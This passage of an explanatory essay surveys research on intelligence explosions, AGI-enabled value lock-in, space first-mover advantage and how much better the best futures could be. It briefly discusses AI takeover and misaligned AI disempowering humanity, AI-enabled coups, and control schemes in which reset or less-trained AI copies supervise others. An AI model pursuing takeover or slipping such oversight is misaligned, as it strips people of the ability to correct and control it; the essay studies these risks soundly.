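Ord doubts that generation times could get close to zero. An AI can rewrite its own instructions in seconds, but designing a better way to train a model takes months, and replacing the most advanced chip-making technology takes decades. He thinks growth could plausibly start as an exponential at the pace of human research, speed up as AI shortens generation times, settle into a much faster exponential, and level off as AI approaches some limit.

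This changes the expected shape of the curve but is hardly reassuring. Ord notes that if AI merely made its own development ten times faster, without an explosion, we would still get a decade of progress every year and face many of the same dangers. His result also makes an explosion harder to recognise in advance. If growth rises from 10% a month to 20% and then 30%, it is faster than exponential, but we can't tell from those figures whether there will be an asymptote. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times.

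In a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord said that self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion. One reason, given in the summary *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, is that writing code may not be what holds AI research back. Researchers also have to choose which experiments to run and notice which conceptual problems matter. Ord still thinks the chance of an explosion is high enough to prepare for.

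### Compute, experiments and training time

AI researchers may have plenty of ideas but too few chips to test them on. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms let experiments use less computing power, and that some improvements, such as better tools and instructions for an existing model, need no large experiments. But they admit that past progress may have depended on growing computing power, because each increase in scale opened up new discoveries that were easy to make. Assuming a fixed stock of chips, they lower their best guess for *r* to between about 0.5 and 2.

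Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* strengthens this objection. Much of the measured gain in software efficiency might come from a few innovations that help more as training runs get larger. If so, researchers with a fixed stock of chips would lose much of the benefit. Davidson has since accepted that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if the computing power used for training stopped growing, and that this would halve *r*. Halving the image-recognition estimate of 1.4 gives 0.7, the fizzling case in the table. This is the most serious of the proposed bottlenecks to a software-only explosion, though it matters less if companies keep adding chips.

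The largest training runs also take months. If better algorithms made training 30 times more efficient, a company could train a model ten times larger in a third of the time. Eth and Davidson think developers could keep shortening training runs this way, so training time would delay an explosion but not prevent it. Ord expects training runs to reach a minimum length. Progress could still be very fast after that, but the length of a run would limit how often the gains could compound.

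### Data

In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson considers a different shortage, that of training data. Today's AI needs far more examples than a person does to learn a skill, and nobody has recorded millions of examples of every job. Davidson argues that AI that is superhuman at AI research could invent a learning method that needs as few examples as people do. A network trained to play chess is bad at Go, but the same method can train a network to play Go. He therefore expects a method discovered inside a data centre to work for tasks outside it too.

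The shortage could still slow the explosion itself. Companies now improve their data by paying experts to demonstrate their work, or by having AI rebuild software that people wrote. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have no better human work to learn from and will have to produce its own examples. It will also invent techniques that nobody has written about. Today's models understand current methods partly because people have explained them in millions of articles and programs, so AI that matches human researchers on existing methods might fall behind them on the ones it invents.

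Davidson thinks both problems would slow each step by about the same proportion. If successive improvements would otherwise have taken 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and each now takes 50% longer, they take 3, 2.25 and about 1.7 months. Progress is slower but still accelerates. But if the slowdown factor grew by a third at every step, from 1.5 to 2 to about 2.7, each improvement would take 3 months and the acceleration would disappear. Davidson gives reasons to expect the factor to stay roughly constant, but nobody has yet been able to measure it.

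Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports guesses that companies already use around 20% of their computing power to generate data. Davidson told the publication that "the market economy will find a way." Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, doubts that money could overcome the problem within months, because AI needs data to master the research process itself. Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) also argues that automating AI research would not be enough to produce superintelligence in every domain. Davidson's account allows for such a gap temporarily, since he expects AI to improve much faster at AI research than at many other jobs during the explosion.

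### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects to the growth assumptions themselves. He grants that AI may reach human level, but doubts that its intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and gives four more reasons for doubt.

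Good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Growth also runs into bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest can't be sped up, the whole process is only ten times faster. Transistors face physical limits too, since the best ones are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. Chess computers' power has grown exponentially over the decades, but their ratings have risen only linearly.

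The last argument depends on the choice of scale. Ord points out that a chess rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, which gives the odds that one player beats another. The chess record therefore looks linear in ratings but exponential in odds. Neither scale is the true measure of intelligence, so we can't tell from the chess record whether progress is slow or fast.

The argument that ideas get harder to find has held up better, and defenders of an explosion now build it into their models. *r* can be above 1 even though each doubling takes more research than the last. Thorstad's example of a bottleneck limits the speed-up to tenfold, which would rule out a vertical asymptote but not a decade of AI progress in a year.

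AI has improved quickly since Thorstad wrote. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) conclude that effective computing power has grown at least tenfold a year. They multiply three yearly trends: computing power per dollar has improved 1.5-fold, spending on hardware has grown 2.5-fold, and algorithms have become three times as efficient. They also list feats from 2026, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Neither physical limits nor a shortage of ideas stopped AI near its 2024 level.

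But Thorstad didn't predict that. His claim was about growth after AI reaches human level, and most of the progress since 2024 came while people were still directing the research. Genewein and colleagues agree with him that sustained hyperbolic growth, which would approach infinity at a finite date, is a strong assumption, and they say nobody knows when friction would start to slow growth. A better test is whether AI has begun to speed up AI research.

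### Signs and forecasts of a speed-up

The companies' own evidence on this can be weak. In May, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed what the AI company Anthropic had written about automated research in its February risk report. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey was little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its sample size and wording, and because people answer such questions unreliably. It also thought Anthropic had missed the possibility of a large speed-up before AI could do all the research.

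Eth and Davidson propose that companies track how fast their software improves and how much AI raises their employees' productivity, and that they share the figures on software progress with trusted outsiders. Davidson also suggests watching for the point at which a company would make about as much research progress using only its AIs as using only its human researchers. Because people and AI have different strengths, he thinks the two together might then contribute about ten times as much as the people alone.

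Before that point, AI could automate much of the work without greatly speeding up overall progress. If AI instantly did half of a researcher's work and the rest took as long as before, the researcher would finish only twice as fast. A company could even hand most of its coding to AI without progressing much faster if code wasn't what held it back, as Ord suggested.

Even a clear speed-up wouldn't be enough to determine the value of *r*. A one-off doubling of speed could occur whether the feedback loop dies out or leads to an intelligence explosion, and we could tell which only by seeing whether later gains come faster.

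Forecasts of when AI could take over the research differ too. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse thought AI would probably match the whole human research effort within two decades, and could do so in much less than one. They noted that the length of the machine-learning tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. If that trend continued, within three to six years AI could do many tasks that take human experts up to a month.

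Ord told Wiblin that AGI could easily be more than a decade away. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he recommends a mix of work that would hold up whether AGI arrives next year or after 2040.

Whenever it starts, very rapid progress would leave governments little time. If technology moved ten times faster, a law that took two years to pass would come after twenty years' worth of technological change, and officials would have fewer chances to learn from mistakes before the next decision. But in a fast decade, people could also overturn an arrangement almost as quickly as they had set it up. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's compressed century, for example, Europe's colonial empires break up and thirty newly independent states form within one year.

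## Could decisions made in that period last for millions of years?

States that form within a year can disappear as quickly, and after a million years it might make no difference that they existed. Many people suspect that the same is true of almost everything we do now, because later events gradually undo or swamp its effects. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), one of the *Better Futures* essays, MacAskill calls this the "wash-out" objection. People who raise it usually make an exception for extinction, which is permanent.

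MacAskill replies that the exception is smaller than it looks. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilisation before the Earth became uninhabitable. If none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. If both chances are 50%, there is only a 25% chance that human extinction would leave our part of the universe empty. So someone who can't predict which civilisations would be better should value preventing extinction only about a quarter as much as they had.

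AI takeover is a bigger problem for the objection. An AI that disempowered humanity would probably build its own civilisation. To think this would be bad for the far future, we have to judge that its civilisation would be worse than ours and that the difference would last. But if we can make that judgement about AI, it isn't clear why we could never make it about two human governments. Misaligned AI accounts for most of the existential risk in Ord's estimate, so anyone who applies the objection strictly also loses much of the usual case for reducing existential risk.

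This doesn't show that anything besides extinction lasts. MacAskill's argument requires events that could easily have gone another way, and whose effects persist for a large part of civilisation's lifetime and can be expected to be good or bad. History offers few candidates, but he suggests it could still settle into a lasting state, as a roulette ball moves wildly before ending up in one slot. That depends on whether the causes of past change would continue after AGI.

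Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They say much less about whether anyone would build such institutions. They define lock-in as a large fall in uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run. On this definition, society can keep changing after lock-in, but within a narrower range. The definition also covers a dictator who could give up power at any time but never will.

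### Copying values exactly

The people who wrote the Bible still influence the world because they wrote their views down, but nobody can ask them about a technology they never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that people could in future store their values as whole minds. These might be emulations of human brains, or AIs that had spent years learning what an institution's founders meant.

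Stored data decays, but keeping several copies and going with the majority corrects most errors. Suppose each copy of a bit has a 1% chance of flipping in a given period. With three copies, the majority is wrong about once in 3,400 periods, and with five, about once in 100,000. Computers can protect calculations the same way, by running each step on several machines and using the most common answer. The extra hardware needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a million steps to a trillion roughly doubles it.

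This works only if the data is digital and the errors are independent. A meteorite that hits a data centre destroys every copy inside, so the copies have to be far apart. If they are, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could erase them all. Ord put the existential risk from all natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 this century, and machines with nuclear power could survive years of darkness that would kill crops.

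Error correction has the firmest technical basis of the proposed mechanisms, because some critical computer systems already use it. But it protects only against errors. An AI whose hardware works perfectly could still change its goals because of something it learned.

### Institutions run by AGI

MacAskill describes how a dominant government could make a constitution permanent. It would train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. The government would then put this AGI in charge, or build every military and police robot to obey the constitution and refer disputes to the AGI. It would also store copies of the original AGI in many places and load the original to check the working AIs as they learned and changed, as if Americans could still ask Madison and Hamilton what a clause meant. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could inspect the other's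 AIs.

Past governments depended on soldiers and officials who could refuse orders or rebel. A government with an AGI workforce wouldn't need them, which is also why some researchers worry about AI-enabled coups.

The plan requires solving the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI pursue the goals its designers intend. Nobody has solved it yet, but Finnveden and colleagues think solving an easier version would be enough. The institution wouldn't need superintelligence, because human-level AI could run it. It could ban rival AIs, so its own could be slow and expensive. And the founders might accept an AI that only roughly shared their values, since the alternative is to hand power to one human generation after another. If alignment fails completely, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI to end up in charge, so human politics wouldn't carry on as before in that case either.

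Keeping the goals fixed is harder. People's values change with age, social pressure and new arguments. AI designers might be able to remove some of these causes, but an AGI has to keep learning to be useful, and if its goals are spread throughout its thinking, as ours seem to be, learning could alter them. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes several safeguards:

- The institution often resets its AIs to a state it has tested.
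- Copies that have learned less supervise copies that have learned more.
- On important decisions, many copies hear the evidence in different orders and then vote.
- If some argument reliably makes the copies disagree, the institution keeps its AIs away from it.

In the extreme, an institution could forbid philosophy altogether, and an incoherent set of values could survive because nobody examined it.

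The authors are confident about storage and about a dominant institution's ability to defend itself. They are less sure about alignment and drift, because they can't rule out every source of change. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years. They are most confident that one could be stable for a few million years on Earth, because it could achieve that by stagnating completely. So the easiest lock-in to achieve is one that gives up growth and discovery, and many of the people able to impose it might not want that.

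### Long lives and designed successors

When a ruler dies, the successor often has different ideas. The economist Bryan Caplan considered succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. This would require working brain emulation, or an AI that closely imitated him. Medicine that stopped ageing would keep a ruler alive but wouldn't produce copies.

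Long life alone might not be enough to make decisions last. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. The economist Robin Hanson makes a broader objection in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. He argues that firms, cities and nations don't have to die, but their values often change a great deal, and that software still changes and decays even though it doesn't age.

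So an immortal ruler would also need a way to keep the same values. MacAskill suggests that people may become able to edit their own beliefs and preferences. A zealot could make his faith immune to evidence, and a party member could prove her loyalty by making it permanent. Digital people could do this by changing their own code, once someone understood it well enough, while biological people would need far better neuroscience. But people may not want to give up the ability to change their minds. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that almost nobody might choose to build an institution whose goal they couldn't later change.

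Hanson also doubts that an AI's values would form a separate module that stays fixed while the rest of the system learns. This objection is stronger against MacAskill's book than against *AGI and Lock-in*, which proposes resets and votes because values may not be separable. But nobody has tested those safeguards on an AGI.

Values could also outlast the people who hold them if each generation could design the next. Most future minds will probably be AIs, and their makers will choose what the AIs want. A dictator with this power might not need surveillance, because the citizens would sincerely support the regime.

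Values could also become locked in without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones replace them. If moral progress works the same way, parents and companies that gave every new mind the morality of their own day could end that progress without meaning to. This would require precise control over how training or biology produces values, and it wouldn't happen if people chose to let new minds form their own views.

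### World government and competition

A regime that controlled everything inside its borders could still fall to outsiders. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years because Germany lost a war. A world government, or one country with overwhelming power, would not face that danger.

To last that long, a government would also need to prevent rebellion. Finnveden and colleagues calculate that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent at least as much computing power as a human brain uses. The price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, so a rich future government could afford to have a loyal AI watch every inhabitant. They think much less surveillance would probably be enough, provided that nobody could build weapons of mass destruction, raise a rival army or move beyond the government's reach. They are least sure about cybersecurity, since an attack on a highly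 centralised system might cause damage everywhere at once. A ruler could also change their mind, though MacAskill thinks this less likely when nobody can make a dictator listen to opposing arguments.

Hanson's main criticism is that MacAskill uses "value lock-in" for two different processes. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and prevents any deviation. In the other, nobody takes over, and competition between many evolving groups gradually makes the "fittest" values the most common. Hanson thinks a takeover could happen only in Bostrom's scenario, in which a single AI rapidly outgrows everyone else, and he considers that unlikely. He adds that even a power that ruled the Earth would have to compete with alien civilisations in roughly a billion years.

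The point about aliens barely weakens the case for lock-in, because a decision could matter enormously without lasting anywhere near a billion years. The doubt about takeover is more serious, but a takeover may not have to happen the way Bostrom describes. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, a follow-up to his series, Karnofsky suggests that whoever automates research a few months before anyone else could soon have a lead equivalent to several centuries. This again depends on progress speeding up as much as some models predict.

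Karnofsky agrees with Hanson that competition is the hardest source of change to remove. Technology could end ageing and protect against natural disasters, but governments made up of digital people could still attack each other. He says the attacks might stop if one power dominated, if the great powers divided up the galaxy in an enforceable agreement, or if settlements in space were easier to defend than to attack.

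If competition continues, the outcome might still be predictable, with the most productive and aggressive beings filling most of the galaxy. Such a future would last, but it would not meet MacAskill's first condition, because it would come about whatever values people started with. Early decisions would matter only if they restrained the competition.

In his book, MacAskill favours limits on competition between countries and a long period of reflection before anyone does anything irreversible. Hanson warns against restraining competition because he thinks any central power strong enough to enforce MacAskill's proposals could lock in values itself. He guesses that values would converge much faster under such a power than under open competition. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that an institution permanently protecting democratic voting might need some of the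 same methods as one that locked in particular values.

### The first to settle space

Early settlers of space could shape the future without trying to lock anything in. If star systems are easier to defend than to conquer, whoever claims them first can keep them. Auctioning star systems would favour whoever was richest at the time. Later owners could trade, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the initial one.

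MacAskill estimates that the Sun produces enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies. Each craft would carry an AGI and tiny robots that could build an industry on arrival. None of this technology exists, and the advantage to defenders might not last, just as castles and trenches protected people only until someone invented a way past them.

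The contest for our own solar system would come earlier. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, another essay in MacAskill's series, warned that a country or company could use the solar system's resources to turn a temporary technological lead into permanent superiority without fighting, because they might provide a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A commenter on the EA Forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* thought that whoever first began surrounding the Sun with solar collectors would have a high chance of gaining a decisive advantage, if AGI hadn't already settled the matter.

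Forethought's later work gives this a low probability. *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?* (Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse, October 2026) examines two strategies. In "soft lock-out", the first mover occupies the best orbits and lunar sites. This would add only an estimated $49–73 billion to the cost of a rival's project of about $1 trillion. In "hard lock-out", the first mover uses interceptors in orbit to destroy rockets as they launch. A system covering today's fixed launch sites would cost about $150–390 billion to set up, or $0.6–1.6 trillion over 20 years. The United States could afford this and is already planning a missile defence system with similar abilities.

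In the abstract published by Forethought, they estimate about an 85% chance that growth in space gives the first mover a large but recoverable lead, and about a 5% chance that it gives a decisive strategic advantage. In Forethought's podcast episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026), the two researchers discuss how rivals could respond with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and strikes on launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but hold back from using it.

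Some leaders would like such a lead to last. Dinner (2026) reported one example that November in *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation*.

Beyond the solar system, distance makes control much harder. News of a conquest in another galaxy could take millions of years to arrive. Finnveden and colleagues think that colonies could remain true to their founders if every expedition set out with stable values. In Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), Oscar Delaney and Mia Taylor expect colonies to drift apart and argue that a few would eventually become dangerous. One might cause astronomical suffering or waste whole stars in a race for territory. If physics allows it, one might trigger a collapse of the vacuum that spreads at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches.

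They propose that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" AI to enforce a short universal code. It would stay more powerful than anyone in the colony, stop people from building forbidden weapons, and block any new probe that didn't carry a copy of it. Otherwise the colonists would govern themselves. Legitimate authorities could send updates to the code, but these would take a very long time to reach distant colonies.

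Delaney and Taylor acknowledge that their proposal is a form of lock-in. A code that was too broad or too hard to change could stop moral progress, and one that was too narrow or too easy to change would let dangerous groups evade it. If all the nightwatchmen were identical, a single bug could affect every colony, but each additional design would increase the chance that at least one was flawed. Delaney and Taylor would probably oppose their own plan without a guarantee that the AIs would enforce only the agreed code. Because the rules would have to be settled before anyone leaves, governments will need to consider how to do this much sooner than the galactic setting suggests.

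### Lock-in escape velocity

An institution could come to last a million years by securing its power in stages. MacAskill imagines the leaders of a world government who can very probably hold power for 10 years. They use that time to secure the next 20 years, use those 20 to secure the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

The doubling is essential because it greatly reduces the number of terms. Seventeen terms that start at ten years and double in length cover more than a million years, whereas it takes 100,000 terms of ten years each to cover one million. The table shows the chance of surviving all the terms.

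| Chance of surviving each term | 17 doubling terms | 100,000 ten-year terms |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 17% | effectively 0 |
| 99% | 84% | effectively 0 |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 0.005% |

To have even a 90% chance of surviving each term, with each term twice as long as the one before, the leaders would have to cut their risk of losing power from about 1% a year in the first term to about 1 in 6 million a year in the last. Many rulers have extended their hold on power, but none has come close to reducing the risk that much. The argument depends on AGI making such a reduction possible.

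Entrenchment would also be easier to begin if it happened gradually. Finnveden and colleagues note that a group wouldn't need to have all the technology at the start, pay the full cost, or even know which values it wanted to preserve. Rapid change would give leaders a reason to begin, because a human ruler who didn't might face decades' worth of wars and upheavals in a single year. Leaders might, for example, build a surveillance system to stop people from making biological weapons, then find that it also protected their position.

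MacAskill supports his claim that people would try to control the future with examples of religious and political purges. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars killed about 200,000 people, and their faith had disappeared from Europe by 1350. But Mary I's purge, another of his examples, did not last. She burned Protestants and made everyone attend Mass, and a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and executed Catholics. Rulers have often wanted to control the future, but until now they have lacked the means.

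MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose the future will be either excellent or worthless, and both now seem equally likely. By 2100, a well-informed observer would typically have moved from 50–50 to about 79–21 in favor of one outcome or the other. This would settle a great deal but leave most of the uncertainty.

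MacAskill attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. If so, efforts to improve the future could matter even if they didn't affect survival, which is relevant to whether Maxipok is good advice. The figure of a third is best read as a summary of his judgement, since he doesn't derive it from a model. He also cites 2025 forecasts from the forecasting site Metaculus, which put the chance of AGI at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100.

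### Early rules that stick by default

Some early choices might persist without anyone trying to preserve them. AI companies usually treat their "model specs", the documents that describe how their models should behave, as provisional. In Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, James Tillman argues that the rules in today's specs could govern much more capable systems by default.

Tillman identifies four sources of inertia: training data, company processes, users' habits and public expectations. He advises companies to make later changes easier and to watch for "wet cement" moments, when they set a precedent without noticing. For example, a company might decide how its chatbot should respond to requests for help with something the law doesn't clearly cover. Years later, a far more powerful system might follow the same rule inside a government, because users expect it and nobody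 has reconsidered it.

This path-dependence is much weaker than that of an AGI-enforced constitution. A company can rewrite its rules, and a competitor can write different ones. The rules would matter in the very long run only if they were still in force when some stronger mechanism took over, for example if an AI that followed them helped design its successors or advised the people writing a permanent constitution.

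### Would a fast period be special?

Almost none of these mechanisms depends on AI progress being fast. Error correction works just as well whether AGI arrives after a one-year explosion or a century of steady growth. Vinding argues in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* that lock-in could also happen under slow growth, and that people might then have a better chance of influencing it well and less chance of causing harm by accident. He adds that even fast growth might be spread across an economy of machines, with no single system in control. In that case, people might have more influence through laws and social values than through the design of any one AI.

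Vinding's argument is a good reply to the assumption that fast scenarios must have the highest stakes. He also thinks rapid change is unlikely, based on trends in hardware and economic growth. The recent pace of AI progress is evidence against that forecast, but his point about stakes doesn't depend on it.

Speed could still matter in other ways. MacAskill thinks an intelligence explosion would probably concentrate power, because a small lead could quickly grow into a decisive one. Slow growth would give rivals time to catch up and voters time to object. An explosion would also bring many of the relevant technologies within a few years, before anyone had much experience of governing them. Both are reasons to think lock-in is more likely, and more likely to go badly, when growth is fast. The concern about concentrated power largely disappears if growth is widely distributed, as Vinding expects.

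Another argument for lock-in is that societies that haven't locked anything in keep getting new chances to do so, while one that does may never reverse it. Some form of lock-in therefore seems likely over a long enough time. Karnofsky and *AGI and Lock-in* both make versions of this argument. It gives a reason to expect lock-in eventually, but not to expect it this century.

Karnofsky admits that lock-in is a weak point in his case for the "most important century" and describes his original discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy". He thinks most of the case holds without it, because even if nothing became permanent, this century could be our last chance to shape the change from a world run by humans to one run by digital people or AI.

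That would be a momentous change, but it might not make the century pivotal for the long run. If nothing lasts, people could influence who or what runs the world next, but that influence would fade over the following centuries. The exception is a change that ended human civilisation or left it permanently powerless. Even people who raise the wash-out objection have to take extinction seriously.

Karnofsky also replies that this century would be extremely important if it decided whether the long-run future is locked in, shaped by predictable competition, or left open to continual change. This would be true even if the future stayed open, because people would have prevented the other two outcomes. But the argument works only if lock-in or predictable competition was a real possibility to begin with.

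## How much better could the best futures be than a merely good one?

In *No Easy Eutopia* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that the future would probably not be close to the best possible even if we got rid of the worst evils, such as dictatorship, poverty and ill health, and let technology advance. MacAskill calls the opposing view "easy eutopia", and in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours he described it as the common-sense position. If that view were right, lock-in would matter much less, because most of the futures that could become permanent would be about equally good, provided humanity survived, stayed free and grew rich.

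Moorhouse and MacAskill test the view on an imagined future they call "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it as they choose, and all of them are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and they have many cultures to choose from. Bargaining has replaced war, the Earth is a natural paradise, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that this future would be wonderful, but they think it might achieve only a small fraction of what was possible, and that the people living in it might never notice.

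### Errors that nobody would notice

People have often lived among terrible wrongs without recognising them. Slavery and the subjugation of women lasted for millennia because people approved of them, not because societies were too poor to do without them. Wealth alone doesn't correct wrongs like these, which rest on mistaken beliefs. On most moral views, something comparable is happening today. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, and cosmopolitans to the millions of children who die of preventable diseases. Moorhouse and MacAskill add the tens of billions of farmed animals that live in misery each year, whose suffering may cancel most or all of the gains in human wellbeing.

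A common-sense utopia's mistake could simply be that it is too small. On the total view in population ethics, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, so a flourishing galaxy could be worth billions of times as much as one flourishing solar system. Nobody in the smaller civilisation would feel that anything was missing, because extra people elsewhere wouldn't make them better off. But a bigger population isn't better on every view. Critical-level views count only the amount by which each person's lifetime wellbeing exceeds some positive threshold, and subtract any shortfall. A future full of happy but very short-lived digital minds could therefore be excellent on the total view but worse than an empty future on a critical-level view.

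Digital minds raise further problems, since they may come to outnumber biological people by a wide margin. If people own them as they own software today, these minds might have much worse lives than they could have had. If switching one off counts as death, an enormous number could die. Giving them full rights is also risky, because their numbers could grow so fast that they soon hold most of the votes. Anyone who thinks human values have special importance might see that result as the loss of nearly everything worthwhile.

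People could also be wrong about what makes a life go well. Hedonists think it is the quality of conscious experience, others think it is getting what you want, and "objective list" theorists include goods such as knowledge and friendship. Today these theories mostly have the same practical implications, because money, health and education improve lives according to all of them. The implications would differ much more for a civilisation that could design minds. A universe of machines in constant bliss, with no friendships and nothing to learn, might be close to ideal for a hedonist and almost worthless on an objective list theory. The hedonist might in turn consider a universe of people who strive, create and love a tremendous waste of resources.

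Any rule for dividing up space could go wrong. If the first to arrive can keep what they claim, a few people might own almost everything. Equal shares for everyone alive at the time would give much of the universe to people who have no use for it or would use it harmfully. Some environmentalists might want to leave most of it untouched, which others would see as wasting nearly all the value that people could create.

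Even a small error in how a society values the future could cause very large losses. Suppose a society discounts future value by 2% a year without good reason. It would accept a benefit next year in exchange for a loss half as large every year after the first two centuries, because the discounted losses add up to less than the benefit. If the civilisation lasted a million years, the actual losses would total about 500,000 times the benefit.

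Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that there is often no safe choice on these questions, because what one reasonable view recommends is a disaster on another. They don't say which answers are right. But someone with a more relaxed outlook can reply that what matters is whether people live the lives they want, so a hundred billion happy people are enough. The list shows that no single future would satisfy every moral view, but it doesn't show that each view on its own would be satisfied by very few futures.

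Moorhouse and MacAskill also suggest why a near-perfect world seems so close. People often think their lives would be almost ideal if they had one more thing, but once they have it, they want something else. We may misjudge utopias in the same way. This is a reason to distrust the feeling that common-sense utopia is nearly as good as possible, but it isn't evidence that it falls far short.

### Multiplying the factors

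We can make the argument precise by treating the value of the future as a product of several factors, such as how people treat digital minds and whether they have the right theory of wellbeing. If any one factor is close to zero, so is the product. In an example from MacAskill's series, six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is 0.02. Individual lives can be a little like this, since severe depression can ruin a life that is going well in every other way.

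In Moorhouse and MacAskill's toy model, the factors are independent and each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the mean value of the future is 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.03. Three-quarters of futures fall below 0.034, which is barely higher than the mean. The 99.9th percentile is about 0.48.

They call that last figure the best feasible future, but they define "best feasible" by the 99.99th percentile, which in this model is about 0.64. To put the average future on the scale where a best feasible future is worth 1, we divide:

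- using the 99.9th percentile, 0.031 ÷ 0.48 ≈ 0.065;
- using the 99.99th percentile, 0.031 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 0.049.

So the average future achieves about 5% of what is feasible. Only about one future in 160 is mostly-great, meaning it achieves at least half.

These results depend on assumptions that Moorhouse and MacAskill chose for simplicity. The factors may not be independent, because a society wise enough to get one question right might be more likely to get the others right. The uniform distribution makes a score below 0.1 as likely as one above 0.9, and nobody knows whether that is realistic. It also isn't obvious that we should multiply the factors instead of averaging them. The table shows how changing each assumption affects the results.

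| Five factors | Best feasible (99.99th percentile) | Average future, as a share of best feasible | Chance of a mostly-great future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, from 0 to 1, multiplied | 0.64 | 5% | 0.6% |
| All equal to one another, from 0 to 1, multiplied | 1.00 | 17% | 13% |
| Independent, from 0.5 to 1, multiplied | 0.81 | 29% | 8% |
| Independent, from 0.8 to 1, multiplied | 0.92 | 64% | 95% |
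| Independent, from 0 to 1, averaged | 0.92 | 55% | 62% |

Independence between the factors matters, but dropping that assumption doesn't make eutopia easy. Even if all five factors always had the same score, 87% of futures would fall short of mostly-great. The range of scores matters much more. If the worst possible error on any factor reduced value by only a fifth, almost every future would be mostly-great. Averaging the factors instead of multiplying them has a similar effect, because no single failure can then remove more than a fifth of the maximum value. The number of factors also matters. With ten independent factors scored from 0 to 1, the average future achieves less than 1% of the feasible value.

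The model shows how quickly value disappears if single errors can destroy nearly all of it. Defenders of easy eutopia dispute that they can, and multiplying the factors assumes that they can. To settle the dispute, we have to look at what different moral views imply about value.

### Fussy and easygoing views

Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore sort moral views by how many futures each would count as mostly-great. They consider only futures in which humanity survives, and weight each by how likely it would be if people made no more serious effort than they do today to find out what is best and bring it about. A view is "fussy" if it counts very few of these futures as mostly-great, say fewer than 1%. The more it counts as mostly-great, the more "easygoing" it is. A fussy view doesn't imply that we will fail to reach a mostly-great future, because the definition leaves out any increase in effort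 to reach one, whether through moral agreement or through trade between people who disagree.

The comparison is simplest on views where value is linear in resources, such as the total view, because twice the resources can then produce twice the value. People could in principle affect about 20 billion galaxies, so on these views an ideal civilisation that filled the Milky Way and left the others empty would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value.

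Even a future that fills every galaxy could fall far short of the best one. On a linear view, some arrangement of matter produces the most value for the resources it uses, and the best future repeats it as often as possible. That arrangement might be a planet-sized society that lasts for an epoch, or a brief moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. If nearly every other arrangement is less than half as efficient, a mostly-great future has to devote most of the universe to this one or something very similar.

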